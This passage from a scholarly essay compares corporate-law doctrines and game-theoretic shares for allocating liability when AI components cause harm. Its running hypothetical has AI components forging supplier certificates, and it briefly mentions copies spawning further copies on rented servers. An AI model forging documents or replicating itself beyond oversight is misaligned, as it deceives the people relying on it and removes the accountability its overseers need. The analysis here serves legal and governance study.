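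Grouping components by owner removes the dilution, but it doesn't always raise the owner's bill. Suppose A won't approve a purchase without two certificates, so that both forgeries were necessary. Counted separately, the three components pay a third each, and South's bill is €533,333. Grouped by owner, South pays only €400,000. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives the general condition. Merging two players raises their joint share if the other players make the two less useful to each other, and lowers it if the others make them more useful to each other. When one certificate is enough, A's approval makes the second redundant, so grouping raises South's bill. When A requires two, A's approval makes the certificates useful together but not separately, so grouping lowers South's bill. If the companies could choose the division after the damage,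 each would choose the one that made its own bill smaller.

Grouping by owner also removes any financial reason to stop at one forgery, because South's share is half whether one copy forges a certificate or a hundred do. This is still better than separate counting, which rewards the extra forgeries, but a regulator that wants to discourage them would need to penalize each one in addition to requiring compensation for the damage.

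Grouping can also hide useful information about safety. Chockler and Halpern treat a low degree of responsibility as a sign of fault tolerance. If any one of three states is enough for a program to do its job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the program can survive the failure of two. Suppose South runs three honest vetting components, each of which can block a bad supplier. If they are three different models, they may well provide this protection. If they are copies of one model, a single flaw could disable all three, and the low degrees would be misleading. Grouping by owner counts one vetter in both cases. An engineer assessing the system's safety would do better to group the components by model.

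In the original case, grouping by owner gives the same shares as the model division, so South pays twice what it would under the memory division. South could object that grouping by owner ignores the link between B and A's memory. The best answer is that the rule is easy to apply and hard to exploit with copies. These are good reasons to adopt it, but they are not evidence that B and C are one agent.

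The rule is also reliable only if the list of owners is. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, study voters who gain power by dividing their votes among several identities, and a company can do something similar with subsidiaries. If South put B and C into separate companies and a court treated each company as a different owner, South's total share would fall from a half back to a third. With nine subsidiaries and one forger in each, it would be a tenth. To prevent this, the court would have to count the company that owns all the subsidiaries as the single owner.

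## How the law treats companies inside companies

A court that treated South and all its subsidiaries as a single owner would depart from the usual rule. A company is a legal person with its own property, contracts and debts, which lawyers call *separate legal personality*. Its shareholders normally have *limited liability*, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts from their own money. A shareholder can be another company. A *parent* controls a *subsidiary* by owning its shares, but each owes only its own debts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court treated it as a general principle of corporate law that a parent is not liable for what its subsidiaries do.

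A business group can look like one enterprise or a dozen separate companies, and a victim's compensation may depend on which description a court adopts. Courts can move between these descriptions in several ways, which differ in what a claimant must prove and whose money the claimant can reach.

### Ten companies with two taxis each

A taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. Seon was one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company had two taxis, and each taxi allegedly carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. Walkovszky sued all ten companies and their shareholders, claiming that the companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages and were really one business. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide only whether the facts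 he alleged, if true, were grounds for holding Carlton personally liable.

A court *pierces the corporate veil* when it holds someone behind a company liable for the company's debts. New York courts do this "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity", a phrase that gives little guidance by itself, so the majority turned to the rules of agency. Under those rules, anyone who uses control of a company to pursue their own business rather than the company's is liable for what the company does, much as an employer is liable for what an employee does.

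The majority separated two claims that Walkovszky had combined. The first was *enterprise liability*: if Seon was a fragment of a larger business that all ten companies carried on, the larger business should pay. The second was that Carlton should pay if Seon was a front for him, meaning that he was running taxis on his own account and moving personal money in and out of the company as it suited him. Walkovszky had alleged facts to support the first claim but not the second. The majority dismissed the claim against Carlton and let Walkovszky amend it.

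The majority cited an earlier taxi case, *Mangan*, as an example of enterprise liability. Four companies owned the taxis, but an affiliated company, Terminal, put its name on them, repaired them and dispatched them. The court held Terminal liable for an accident even though Terminal held no shares in any of the four.

Enterprise liability might not have helped Walkovszky much. According to Judge Keating's dissent, the companies owned nothing except their taxis, which were apparently mortgaged. Under enterprise liability, Walkovszky could have claimed against twenty mortgaged taxis instead of two. In general, treating several companies as one helps a victim only if the other companies have assets to pay with. Suppose South has set up ten subsidiaries with €50,000 each, two of which run B and C, and a court assigns €400,000 of the damage to South's side. If each subsidiary owes only its own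 debts, the victims can collect €100,000. If all ten are one enterprise, they can collect the full €400,000 from a pool of €500,000. But if each subsidiary has only €5,000, the pool is only €50,000, and the victims will need to reach South itself to collect the rest.

Keating would have held all the shareholders liable. In his view, they had deliberately left the companies without enough capital to cover the accidents a large taxi fleet was bound to cause, and had taken out the income as it came in. He cited a California case about a company that ran a public swimming pool and never had substantial assets. After a girl drowned, one of the company's organisers was personally liable.

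The majority replied that thousands of New York taxi drivers each owned a single cab through a company with minimum insurance. If that wasn't fraud, owning ten such companies wasn't either, and if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. This fairly answers the charge of fraud, but it ignores Keating's point that a business with twenty taxis may earn enough to buy more insurance, while a driver with one taxi may not. Keating doubted that the legislature had set the minimum to protect people who could afford more insurance but had arranged their companies to avoid paying for it.

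### What a parent does itself

A claimant doesn't need to pierce the veil if the parent company did something wrong itself. Bestfoods concerned a chemical plant whose owner, Ott Chemical, had gone out of business and left industrial waste behind. The US government wanted Ott's parent, CPC International, to pay for the clean-up under a federal statute that makes anyone who "owned or operated" a polluting facility liable.

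The trial court held CPC liable because CPC had chosen Ott's board, filled Ott's senior posts with its own people and helped shape Ott's environmental policy. The appeals court reversed. It held that a parent with this kind of control was liable only if there were grounds to pierce the corporate veil, and it found none, since the two companies had kept separate identities and CPC hadn't used Ott to commit fraud.

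The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. It held that a parent has *derivative* liability for its subsidiary's acts only when a court can pierce the veil, but has *direct* liability if it operates the facility itself. To operate a facility in this sense, the parent must manage or carry out work specifically related to the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste, or make decisions about compliance with environmental rules. Reed Smith (1998), a law firm, explained in a note to clients that the test concerns the parent's dealings with the plant, not its general relationship with the subsidiary. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at what CPC's environmental director had done at the plant.

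*U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) discusses the complication that executives often hold posts at both a parent company and its subsidiary. Under Bestfoods, courts generally presume that these executives act for the subsidiary when they do the subsidiary's work. A similar presumption could help when a component belongs to two overlapping agents. If {A,B} and {B,C} are both agents, B's forgery could count as an act of {B,C}, because B forged the certificate while vetting a supplier, the job it shares with C. B's entries in A's memory could count as acts of {A,B}. This works only if someone has defined B's jobs in advance and B keeps to them.

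Direct liability is attractive when the division into agents is unsettled because a court need not settle it. Suppose South wrote the instructions for B and C and decided not to test how they behaved under pressure. A court could examine those decisions without knowing whether B forms an agent with A or with C. But Bestfoods concerns liability under one environmental statute, and a parent's direct liability for other kinds of harm depends on other rules.

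### An undertaking made of several companies

European competition law more readily treats a group of companies as a single entity. Its prohibitions apply to *undertakings*, meaning any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form. An undertaking is an economic unit that may consist of several legal persons.

The leading case on parent companies is the European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009). Producers of choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed, had fixed prices and divided up markets in the 1990s. The European Commission, which enforces competition law, imposed a single fine of €20.99 million on five companies in the Akzo Nobel group. The top company had taken no part in the cartel, but it owned all the shares in the other four, directly or through one of the others. The Commission made the five *jointly and severally liable*, meaning it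 could demand the whole sum from any of them but collect it only once.

The Court upheld the decision, holding that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary that has broken the competition rules, the Commission may presume that the parent exercised a decisive influence over it and that the two form one undertaking. The parent can rebut the presumption with evidence that the subsidiary acted independently, including evidence about any economic, organisational or legal link between them, not just who set prices. The companies objected that this amounted to liability without fault. The Court answered that the undertaking, which included the parent, had committed the infringement.

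The presumption decides who loses if nobody can answer the hard question. The Commission argued that this was reasonable because a company knows its own internal workings far better than a regulator does. A court could adopt a similar rule for AI organizations by presuming that components with the same owner form one agent and requiring the owner to prove otherwise. In the forged certificates case, South would then have to show that B belonged with A, and it would fail because the evidence for the two divisions is evenly balanced. The court would adopt the model division by default, without anyone having to claim that it was true.

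Such a presumption is fair only if the other side has a real chance to rebut it. When Air Liquide tried to show that its subsidiary Chemoxal was independent, the Commission replied only that the evidence was insufficient. An EU court faulted the Commission for this, and the law firm Soulier Avocats concluded that the Commission would have to explain why such evidence is insufficient.

The Akzo case also shows how the choice of unit affects the size of a penalty. A fine may not exceed 10% of an undertaking's annual turnover. The Akzo Nobel group had a turnover of €13 billion, so the limit was €1.3 billion. The companies argued that the fine was more than 10% of the turnover of one of the five, Akzo Nobel Functional Chemicals, but a lower EU court rejected the argument. That company did not exist until June 1999, eight months after the cartel ended. Like the thief's personite, it had to answer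 for something that happened before it began. The Commission held it responsible as the successor because it had taken over most of the choline chloride business from its parent.

US law presumes the opposite, as Constantine Cannon's *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU's Akzo Nobel Case* points out. It treats a parent company as separate from its subsidiaries until someone shows otherwise.

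Within an undertaking, a subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's conduct. Between 1997 and 1999, a company called Sumal bought two trucks from Mercedes Benz Trucks España, a Spanish subsidiary of Daimler. In 2016 the Commission found that Daimler had colluded with fourteen other truck makers on prices. Sumal sued the Spanish subsidiary for €22,204.35, but a court in Barcelona dismissed the claim because the Commission's decision hadn't mentioned the subsidiary.

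The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) allows a cartel's victim to claim damages from a subsidiary for its parent's infringement, on two conditions. The claimant must prove that economic, organisational and legal links united the parent and the subsidiary, and that the subsidiary's business had a specific link to the subject of the infringement. Selling the same products that the cartel covered would normally meet the second condition. The subsidiary need not have taken part in the cartel. It must be able to dispute that it belonged to the same undertaking as its parent, but it can't deny an infringement that the Commission has already found.

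*The Theory of Economic Unit and the 'Downward' Liability of Subsidiaries* (2022), a case note, opposes this result. One reason for doubt is that a subsidiary has no power over its parent. We can blame a parent for failing to supervise its subsidiary, but it would make no sense to blame the Spanish company for failing to supervise Daimler. The rule is easier to defend as a way to make compensation accessible, since a Spanish customer can sue a Spanish company at home.

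The Court called the undertaking a "functional concept" because its members depend on which infringement is at issue. If a parent has one subsidiary that sells trucks and another that sells insurance, the undertaking might be the parent and the truck seller for a truck cartel, and the parent and the insurer for an insurance cartel. These two undertakings overlap but don't conflict, because a court never has to use both for the same infringement. Investigators of an AI organization could likewise use the model division to look for the cause of the forgeries and the memory division to trace how information reached A. They would still need another way to allocate the €800,000 loss, because the two divisions allocate it differently.

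### One worker with two employers

The smaller units discussed so far had a common owner. In 2005, in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*, the Court of Appeal in England considered a worker whom two unrelated businesses shared.

Viasystems hired Thermal Transfer to install air conditioning in a factory. Thermal Transfer subcontracted some of the work to Darwell, which obtained labourers from a third firm, CAT. CAT sent a fitter, Mr Megson, and his mate, Mr Strang. They worked under the supervision of Mr Horsley, whom Darwell had engaged. Megson sent Strang to fetch some fittings. On his way back, Strang took a short cut through some ducting instead of using the boards laid out for walking on. He set off the sprinklers and flooded the factory.

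Strang had been negligent, and an employer is usually vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work. English courts had assumed since 1826 that only one employer could be liable for a single act, so the trial judge had to choose between Darwell and CAT, and chose CAT. The Court of Appeal found that no binding authority supported the assumption and held both firms liable. According to a note on the case by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Court split the damages equally between the two firms because Megson and Horsley had each been entitled to tell Strang how to do his work.

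The two judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice May focused on control, asking who had the right, and perhaps the duty, to prevent the negligent act. Lord Justice Rix asked whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that it was just to hold both responsible for him. The UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's test in *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012). In that case, 170 men alleged that they were abused at a residential school where some teachers were brothers of a Catholic institute. The school's managers employed the brothers, but the institute sent them there, set rules for their conduct and received their earnings. The Court examined each relationship separately rather than asking which was closer. It held that the institute shared liability with the managers, partly because, according to the Court's press summary, placing brothers in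 a residential school greatly increased the risk of abuse.

Dual vicarious liability suits component B better than anything in company law. B belongs to South but writes to the memory that North's purchasing depends on. Under Rix's test, a court could find that B was part of both companies' work and hold both liable for B's forgery, without having to decide whether B was more closely connected with A or with C. If the court split the damage equally, as in Viasystems, each company would bear €400,000. North might reply that B was only a supplier's tool, and a single memory link may be too little to make B part of North's business.

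Vicarious liability also faces a technical obstacle, because it makes one party answer for a wrong that another has committed, and B is not a legal person that can commit one. A court or legislature would have to extend the doctrine to software, or else look for negligence by people at North and South. The reasons for the doctrine would still apply fairly well. The Supreme Court mentions that employers usually have more money and insurance than the employee, benefit from the employee's work and create the risk by assigning that work. The same is true of a company that deploys AI components such as B, which has no money.

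### A company with compartments

Some legal systems let a business divide itself without creating subsidiaries. In 1996, Delaware became the first US state to allow a limited liability company to contain several *series* (Hering and Russell, *Series LLCs*, 2025). Each series can have its own assets, members, managers and purpose. Investment funds use the form most often, but almost any business can adopt it.

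A *protected series* exists inside a larger company, but creditors can enforce its debts only against its own assets. It can sign contracts, own property, and sue and be sued in its own name. The limit on liability applies only if the company's internal agreement provides for it, its public certificate gives notice of it, and its records account for each series' assets separately.

Outsiders learn very little from the public notice. Under the Delaware Code's *Series of members, managers, limited liability company interests or assets* (2022), the notice need not name any particular series, and it is valid even if no series exists yet. The records can identify assets by a formula or percentage instead of listing them one by one, provided that anyone applying it would reach the same result. The same people may manage every series. A customer could therefore deal with a company for years without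 knowing how many series it had or which one owed money to whom.

A series company is the closest legal equivalent to an organization with an unsettled number of agents, and it makes the incentive to split even stronger. Suppose South put B and C into two series, and a court that used the Shapley value counted each series as a separate owner. North would bear two thirds of the damage, because it required A's approval but only one of the two certificates. South's total share would fall from a half to a third, as it would with two subsidiaries, but South would not have to register either series. Delaware also lets a series pay out money to its members as long as its remaining assets cover its own debts. Hering and Russell note that this appears to permit a payment that leaves the company as a whole insolvent.

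Other laws have been slow to accommodate series companies. According to Project Finance NewsWire's *"Protected" versus "registered" series LLCs*, these companies had increasing difficulty complying with statutes such as Delaware's commercial code. Delaware responded by adding the *registered series*, which must file its own certificate, pay an annual tax of $75, and have a name that begins with the name of the company it belongs to. In return, the state can certify that the series is in good standing, and lenders can be surer of their claims on its assets, assurances that a company's private division into series evidently did not give outsiders.

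### Does the law follow a pattern?

Across these cases, courts seem to start with the registered company, replace it with a larger or smaller unit when a particular purpose requires it, and sometimes hold two levels liable at once.

The starting point fits American law well. EU competition law starts instead with the undertaking, which commits the infringement, and turns to the registered companies afterwards. The European Court of Justice requires the Commission to attribute each infringement to a legal person that it can fine, since an undertaking has no bank account of its own.

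Courts replace the unit less often than the pattern suggests. They do it openly in Akzo and Sumal, and under enterprise liability. But in Bestfoods the parent and the subsidiary remain two companies, and the parent is liable for what it did itself. In Viasystems, the judges found that one act could have the connection needed for liability to two parties, without merging Darwell and CAT or deciding which of them Strang belonged to. When a division is unsettled, this approach is more useful than searching for the correct unit, because it can proceed while the boundary is still in dispute.

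The claim about several levels is the best supported. The five Akzo companies stood at four levels of ownership, and all were liable for the same fine. Under the statute in Bestfoods, a subsidiary could be liable as the owner of a plant and its parent as the operator. Neither outcome requires the same sum to be paid twice, so the law already has a practical answer to the worry that nested agents would double the compensation.

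The results are still hard to predict. In Walkovszky's case, the trial court dismissed the claim against Carlton, a divided appeal court restored it, and a divided higher court dismissed it again. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, three courts used three different tests on the same facts. Before that decision, according to Hopkins (1999), federal appeals courts had followed two contradictory lines of cases for years. Some courts held a parent company liable for general involvement in a subsidiary's business, even if the parent had no specific part in the pollution. Vicarious liability has attracted similar criticism. The legal scholar McIvor called the newer English test "much too vague and unpredictable".

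Claimants who want to hold a US parent company liable for its subsidiary's actions face a high threshold, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's guide *United States* (2021). They must show that the subsidiary was the parent's agent or its *alter ego*, meaning that the two were not really separate. Results could still be predictable if courts nearly always reject these claims. The share of claimants who win in reported judgments wouldn't show whether courts do so, because parties tend to settle the clear cases and leave judges with many close ones.

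The main defence of separate entities is that people need to know in advance what they stand to lose. Even Keating, in his dissent, quotes a Supreme Court opinion stating that large businesses and huge investments rest on the assumption of limited liability. Separate entities also help lenders, who can examine one company's accounts without investigating everything else its owner does. This defence is stronger for people who choose to deal with a company than for people it injures. A bank can refuse to lend to a company with two mortgaged taxis, or charge it more, but Walkovszky could not check who owned the taxi before it hit him.

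### What companies have before anything goes wrong

All these courts knew from the start who the legal persons were. New York's vehicle records connected the taxi with Seon. Nobody doubted which companies belonged to the Akzo Nobel group or who owned their shares, and everyone in the Viasystems case agreed that Strang was one man. The judges had to decide how to group known parties or which of them should pay. Even in cases about unidentified wrongdoers, the suspects are usually known. By contrast, dividing an AI organization by memory gives a different list of parties from dividing it by model.

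An agent such as {A,B} also has no assets. If a court holds a subsidiary liable, the claimant can at least collect whatever the subsidiary owns. A judgment against {A,B} would be worthless unless someone made it a debt of North or South. Because {A,B} contains a component from each, the court would need a further rule to divide that debt between them.

Companies also have officers, who can receive a claim, find the relevant documents and change how the business operates. A company can also dispute where the boundary is drawn, and the Spanish truck company had a right to argue that it was not part of Daimler's undertaking. In the forged certificates case, North and South would each argue for the division that reduced its own liability, and no one would represent {A,B}.

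Timing is another difficulty. In the Sumal case, the claimant had to prove that the parent and the subsidiary formed an economic unit when the infringement occurred. This is feasible for companies, because changes of ownership leave dated documents and don't usually happen within minutes. But B could have been linked to A's memory when B forged the certificate and no longer linked when A approved the purchase, so a court would have to decide which moment counts as well as how to divide the organization into agents.

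These differences matter less when solvent, registered companies own all the components. A court can then apply company law to North and South without deciding how many AI agents there are. The analogy is weakest when the components have no clear owner, for instance when copies have started further copies on rented servers under several accounts. The same difficulty can arise with a registered company if an AI system runs it and no human officer knows what the system is doing. A claimant might then identify the company from the register but find no one who could explain how the certificates were forged.

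## Averaging responsibility over the candidate divisions

If investigators can't choose between the memory division and the model division, North and South are left arguing over €200,000. The investigators could work out the shares under both divisions and average them.

They would start by listing the admissible divisions, meaning those that the evidence and the chosen procedure don't rule out. Next they would give each division a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculate every component's share under each division by the same rule, such as the Owen value. For two divisions, a component's averaged share is then:

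(weight of division 1 × share under division 1) + (weight of division 2 × share under division 2)

With equal weights on the two tied divisions, A's share is 5/8, halfway between its 1/2 under the model division and its 3/4 under the memory division. B's share stays at 1/4 because it is the same under both. C's is 1/8, halfway between 1/4 and 0. North pays €500,000 and South pays €300,000.

The shares to average must be those of components or companies, because {A,B} isn't an agent under the model division and so has no share there. The rule must also apply to every candidate division. The Owen value, for example, can't be used when agents overlap.

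Nobody seems to have published this method, which combines ideas that researchers developed for other purposes. The closest of these is the "degree of blame", a party's expected degree of responsibility given what it knew. Halpern illustrates it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern also suggests putting probabilities on causal models when we are unsure how the world works. Averaging over divisions applies the same idea to uncertainty about which agents there are.

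The other parts come from game theory. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, are among those who express responsibility as numerical shares. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024), in *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*, derive the Shapley value from the expected worth of a random partition of the players. They use the random partition for calculation, not to represent uncertainty about who the players are.

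Research on failures in AI organizations uses a single list of components. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing such failures, starts from a fixed set of components and attributes a failure to the component that was acting when the failure became inevitable. If a verifier should have caught an earlier mistake and didn't, it attributes the failure to the verifier. By that rule, A alone would be responsible for the defective part if its job was to check certificates, because the damage was still avoidable until A approved the purchase.

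### Two hunters and one eye

Courts have long dealt with harms that any of several parties might have caused. Normally a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and loses if the probabilities are even. If a claim for part of the €800,000 depended on one of the tied divisions, whoever had to prove that division correct would lose.

The Supreme Court of California made an exception in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with Tice and Simonson. When a bird flew up between them and Summers, both men fired towards him from 75 yards away with the same kind of shot. One pellet struck his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and nobody could tell which of the two guns that pellet had come from.

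The court held each man liable for the whole damage unless he could show that he had not caused it. Both had been negligent, and Summers would have recovered nothing if each could escape liability for lack of proof. The court left the two men to divide the cost between themselves.

Under joint and several liability, the rule under which the Akzo Nobel companies owed their fine, a victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then recover a *contribution* from the others. Under *several* liability, each party owes only its own share. In the case of the forged certificates, joint and several liability would let the victims collect €800,000 from North, which could use the averaged shares to claim €300,000 back from South. If South were bankrupt, North would lose that €300,000. Under several liability, the victims would lose it instead and receive only €500,000.

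### Shares of a market and shares of a risk

The rule for the two hunters is hard to apply when there are hundreds of suspects. In the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell claimed that her tumour came from DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and too much time had passed to find out whose product her mother took. Only five companies were parties to the appeal, so it was quite possible that none of them had made the DES she took.

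The court let the claim proceed if Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it could show that it hadn't made the drug her mother took. One company had already done so by proving that it began making DES after Sindell was born. The court accepted that nobody could calculate the shares exactly. It defended the rule mainly by arguing that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had done.

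Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay although it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. This is true of any single case. The majority's answer works only over many cases, where the amount a company pays to people it didn't harm roughly offsets the amount it avoids paying to people it did harm.

The House of Lords went further in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in most and possibly all cases. He had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company, for about six months at another that later became Corus, and for at least three short periods while self-employed. The disease probably starts from a single exposure, and scientists couldn't identify which one. The House had already decided in *Fairchild* that a worker in this position could sue any employer that had wrongfully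 exposed him. In *Barker* it had to decide how much each employer owed.

The trial judge had made Corus liable for all the damages, less 20% for Mr Barker's own carelessness, because mesothelioma is a single injury that can't be divided among those who caused it. The first company was insolvent, so Corus could not recover a contribution from it. The Lords held by four to one that an employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann conceded that nobody can cause part of a mesothelioma, but said that a chance can be divided, as when one person buys a whole book of raffle tickets and another buys one. In his view, someone who only may have caused a harm has a reason to pay less that someone who did cause it, along with others, does not have.

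Proportional liability was hard on victims whose employers were insolvent. In one of the cases decided with Barker's, insolvent employers with insolvent insurers accounted for 83.22% of the time a Mr Patterson was exposed to asbestos. If risk were measured by time, his family could have recovered less than 17% of its loss. After what Insurance Law Monthly calls a "major public outcry", Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within the year. Section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006* makes each responsible employer jointly and severally liable for the whole damage. Contributions between employers normally follow the length of exposure, but the employers can agree on another basis or a court can choose one.

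Parliament didn't extend this to other diseases. In the Court of Appeal's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016), a man had died of lung cancer from asbestos. His family sued six employers that together accounted for 35.2% of his exposure, according to the law firm Cooley, and each had to pay only its own share. English law therefore uses shares of risk for both diseases, but the diseases differ in whether the victims or the solvent employers bear the shares of employers that can't pay.

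Barker's case is the closest legal analogue to averaging over divisions, and Parliament's response to it suggests an improvement. A court could use averaged shares to divide the damages between North and South while letting the victims recover the full amount from either. The victims would then not need to take a position on how many agents there were.

A Brazilian judge took a harsher approach in 2019, when a woman sought support for her daughter from one of two identical twins. DNA tests on both men were positive, and neither would say which of them was the father. The judge found they had acted in bad faith and ordered both to pay, the Star-Advertiser reported. Each owed 230 reais a month, so the girl received twice the usual amount, according to Irish Legal News' *And finally… double trouble*. Averaging would have charged each twin half the usual amount. Double payment makes sense as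 a penalty for hiding the answer, and a court might treat a company that deleted its logs similarly. But it would be unfair to penalise North and South for a tie that remains after both have disclosed everything.

### When there is no missing fact

In all these cases, the candidates were distinct and only the facts were unknown. Tice and Simonson were two men, and a good enough camera would have shown whose pellet hit Summers. But in the case of the forged certificates, everyone already knows what A, B and C did, and the candidates are two ways of grouping the same components.

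How much this matters depends on why the division is unsettled. If the investigators don't know whether C could read A's memory, the weights are ordinary probabilities about a fact, and the asbestos cases are a close parallel. If the tie comes from using two criteria for what makes something one agent, a weight of one half means that the investigators take the two criteria equally seriously, not that the memory division has an even chance of being true.

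If no fact makes one division correct, averaging cannot be defended the way market-share liability is. Each maker of DES had done some definite amount of harm, which its payments would approximate over many cases. North's payments would have no such amount to approximate, even over a thousand similar accidents. Averaging has to be defended instead as a fair way to settle a dispute in which neither company has the better argument.

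Joint and several liability suits the case of the forged certificates better than it suited Barker's. Lord Hoffmann thought it unfair to make an employer pay in full when it might not have caused any of the harm. That doubt doesn't arise here, because both companies ran components that were causes of the damage under the NESS test. The victims would still need to show that each company was at fault or liable under some other rule.

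Letting the claim fail would also create a bad incentive. Lord Bingham pointed out in *Fairchild* that if uncertainty defeated every claim, an employer could make itself immune by hiring only people whom others had already exposed to asbestos. Likewise, if an unsettled division defeated every claim, companies would benefit from linking their components so that no detector could determine how they divide into agents.

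### Where the weights come from

The Californian court based its weights on sales figures, and English courts base theirs on length of exposure. Neither measure has an obvious counterpart for divisions. A detector's scores are a poor substitute, because they measure how well a division meets some criterion, not how likely it is to be right. In integrated information theory's example with three units, a pair scored 0.17 and the trio 0.13, but that does not make the pair 30% more likely to be the right answer. Scores from different detectors may also be on different scales.

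Equal weights seem neutral, but the result depends on which divisions are on the list:

| Weights | A | B | C | North pays | South pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on the two tied divisions | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | €500,000 | €300,000 |
| Equal on the two tied divisions and "all separate" | 23/36 | 2/9 | 5/36 | €511,111 | €288,889 |
| Equal on all five partitions | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | €533,333 | €266,667 |

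The shares in the last row are the same as those for three separate agents. By a theorem in *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009), the expected Owen value equals the Shapley value whenever the weights are symmetric, meaning that renaming the players wouldn't change them. An investigator who knows nothing about how the components group together, and so weights the partitions symmetrically, will therefore always get the shares for separate agents. Averaging gives a different answer only when evidence favours some groupings over others.

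Symmetry in the system sometimes justifies equal weights, as when C writes to A's memory exactly as B does. Averaging over the divisions {A,B},{C} and {A,C},{B} then gives A 3/4 of the responsibility and B and C 1/8 each. The original case has no such symmetry, because shared memory and a shared model are different kinds of link.

The best reply is to fix the weights before anything goes wrong, by contract or by statute. The *Compensation Act 2006* similarly makes length of exposure the normal basis for contributions. The weights would still be chosen rather than discovered, but choosing them in advance at least makes it harder for either company to bend them in its own favour. The amount in dispute is also limited. If p is the weight of the model division and the memory division has the rest, North pays €600,000 − €200,000 × p, so moving ten percentage points of weight from one division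 to the other changes North's payment by only €20,000.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose the organization also contains D, a component that formats dates and had nothing to do with the purchase. D runs on a different model from the others, so sorting by model puts it in a group by itself. Sorting by memory is less clear, because D reads a little of every other component's memory. It could belong with A and B, with C, or by itself. There are now four admissible divisions, three based on memory and one based on model.

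D's share is zero in all four divisions, and the shares of A, B and C are the same as before. But if the four divisions have equal weights, the three versions of the memory division have three quarters of the total weight. North's bill then rises from €500,000 to €550,000 because of a component that did nothing. With more components like D, the model division could lose nearly all its influence.

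The makers of DES raised a similar problem in the Californian court when they argued that, with about 200 possible culprits, any particular company was unlikely to have made the drug that caused the harm. The court avoided this problem by measuring each company's chance by its share of sales instead of counting companies. If a company had split in two, the combined share of the two halves would have been the same as before.

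Investigators can do the same by weighting families of divisions instead of single divisions. If the memory signal and the model signal each have half the weight, the three versions of the memory division share one half, and North pays €500,000 again. This fails if people cannot agree on what counts as a family. For instance, two signals might both track communication, one through shared memory and the other through messages, and people could disagree about whether they were two criteria or one criterion measured twice. Each company would have a reason to commission more detectors of the kind that favoured it, so it is safer to settle the signals and their weights in advance.

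### A figure that no division supports

A's averaged share is 5/8, although it should be 1/2 if the model division is right and 3/4 if the memory division is right. The average can also break a pattern that holds under every candidate division. C's share is always either equal to B's or zero, but on average it is half of B's, and no account of who the agents were would explain why. The three-judge court had a similar problem when its votes led to a verdict that no judge accepted.

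This is less damaging for compensation than it seems. No employer in the asbestos cases caused 30% of a cancer, but a payment of 30% may still be the fairest one available. If one of the two divisions is correct, a court that averages them will be wrong about North's bill by €100,000. A court that tosses a coin between them has an even chance of being exactly right or wrong by €200,000. The expected error is the same, so averaging is no more accurate, but it protects both companies from the larger error. If neither division is correct, there is no error to reduce, and the average is a compromise between two equally strong claims.

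This reply doesn't work for remedies that can't be applied in part. If the memory division suggests cutting B's link to A, and the model division suggests retraining the model that B and C share, doing half of each repair may fix nothing. An engineer should make both repairs, or choose the one that would do more good regardless of which division is right.

### Half a murderer

Suppose the police know that one of two suspects committed a murder and that the other had nothing to do with it, and the evidence against each is equally strong. One is fully to blame and the other is innocent, even though we can't tell which is which. If a court gave each of them half the sentence for murder, it would be certain to punish an innocent person. Averaging the blame assigned to A, B and C would be the same mistake, because it treats the investigators' uncertainty as if it were something the components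 had done.

The firing squad doesn't show that blame can be divided by probability, because each of the ten marksmen knowingly took a one-in-ten chance of killing someone, whoever had the live bullets. The probability describes the situation in which they chose to shoot. Lord Hoffmann's argument is similar, since he held each employer liable for a risk that it really had created. The weights on the two divisions, by contrast, describe a difficulty that the investigators ran into afterwards rather than any risk that A, B or C took.

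It therefore seems best to use averaging only for compensation and to state verdicts about blame conditionally. For example, if B and C are one agent, that agent can't use one of its forgeries to excuse the other, and if A and B are one agent, that agent relied on its own forgery. Readers can then see what depends on the division, which a verdict like "C is one eighth to blame" would hide.

Averaging also causes a problem for penalties meant to change an AI agent's behaviour. Arbel and colleagues argue that a sanction has to fall on the agent that did wrong, because an agent is not deterred when the consequences fall on another. If averaging divides the penalty, some of it may fall outside the agent that made the decision, and that agent may bear too little of it to act differently next time. Companies can insure against an averaged bill and build it into their prices, so averaging works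 much better for North and South than for any agent that A, B and C might form.

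## Assigning only what all candidate divisions agree on

Investigators could hold each party responsible only for what every admissible division assigns to it. Under both of the tied divisions, North owes at least €400,000 and South at least €200,000, so neither company can object that those sums depend on where the boundary is drawn. Averaging would bill North €500,000, an amount it owes under neither division.

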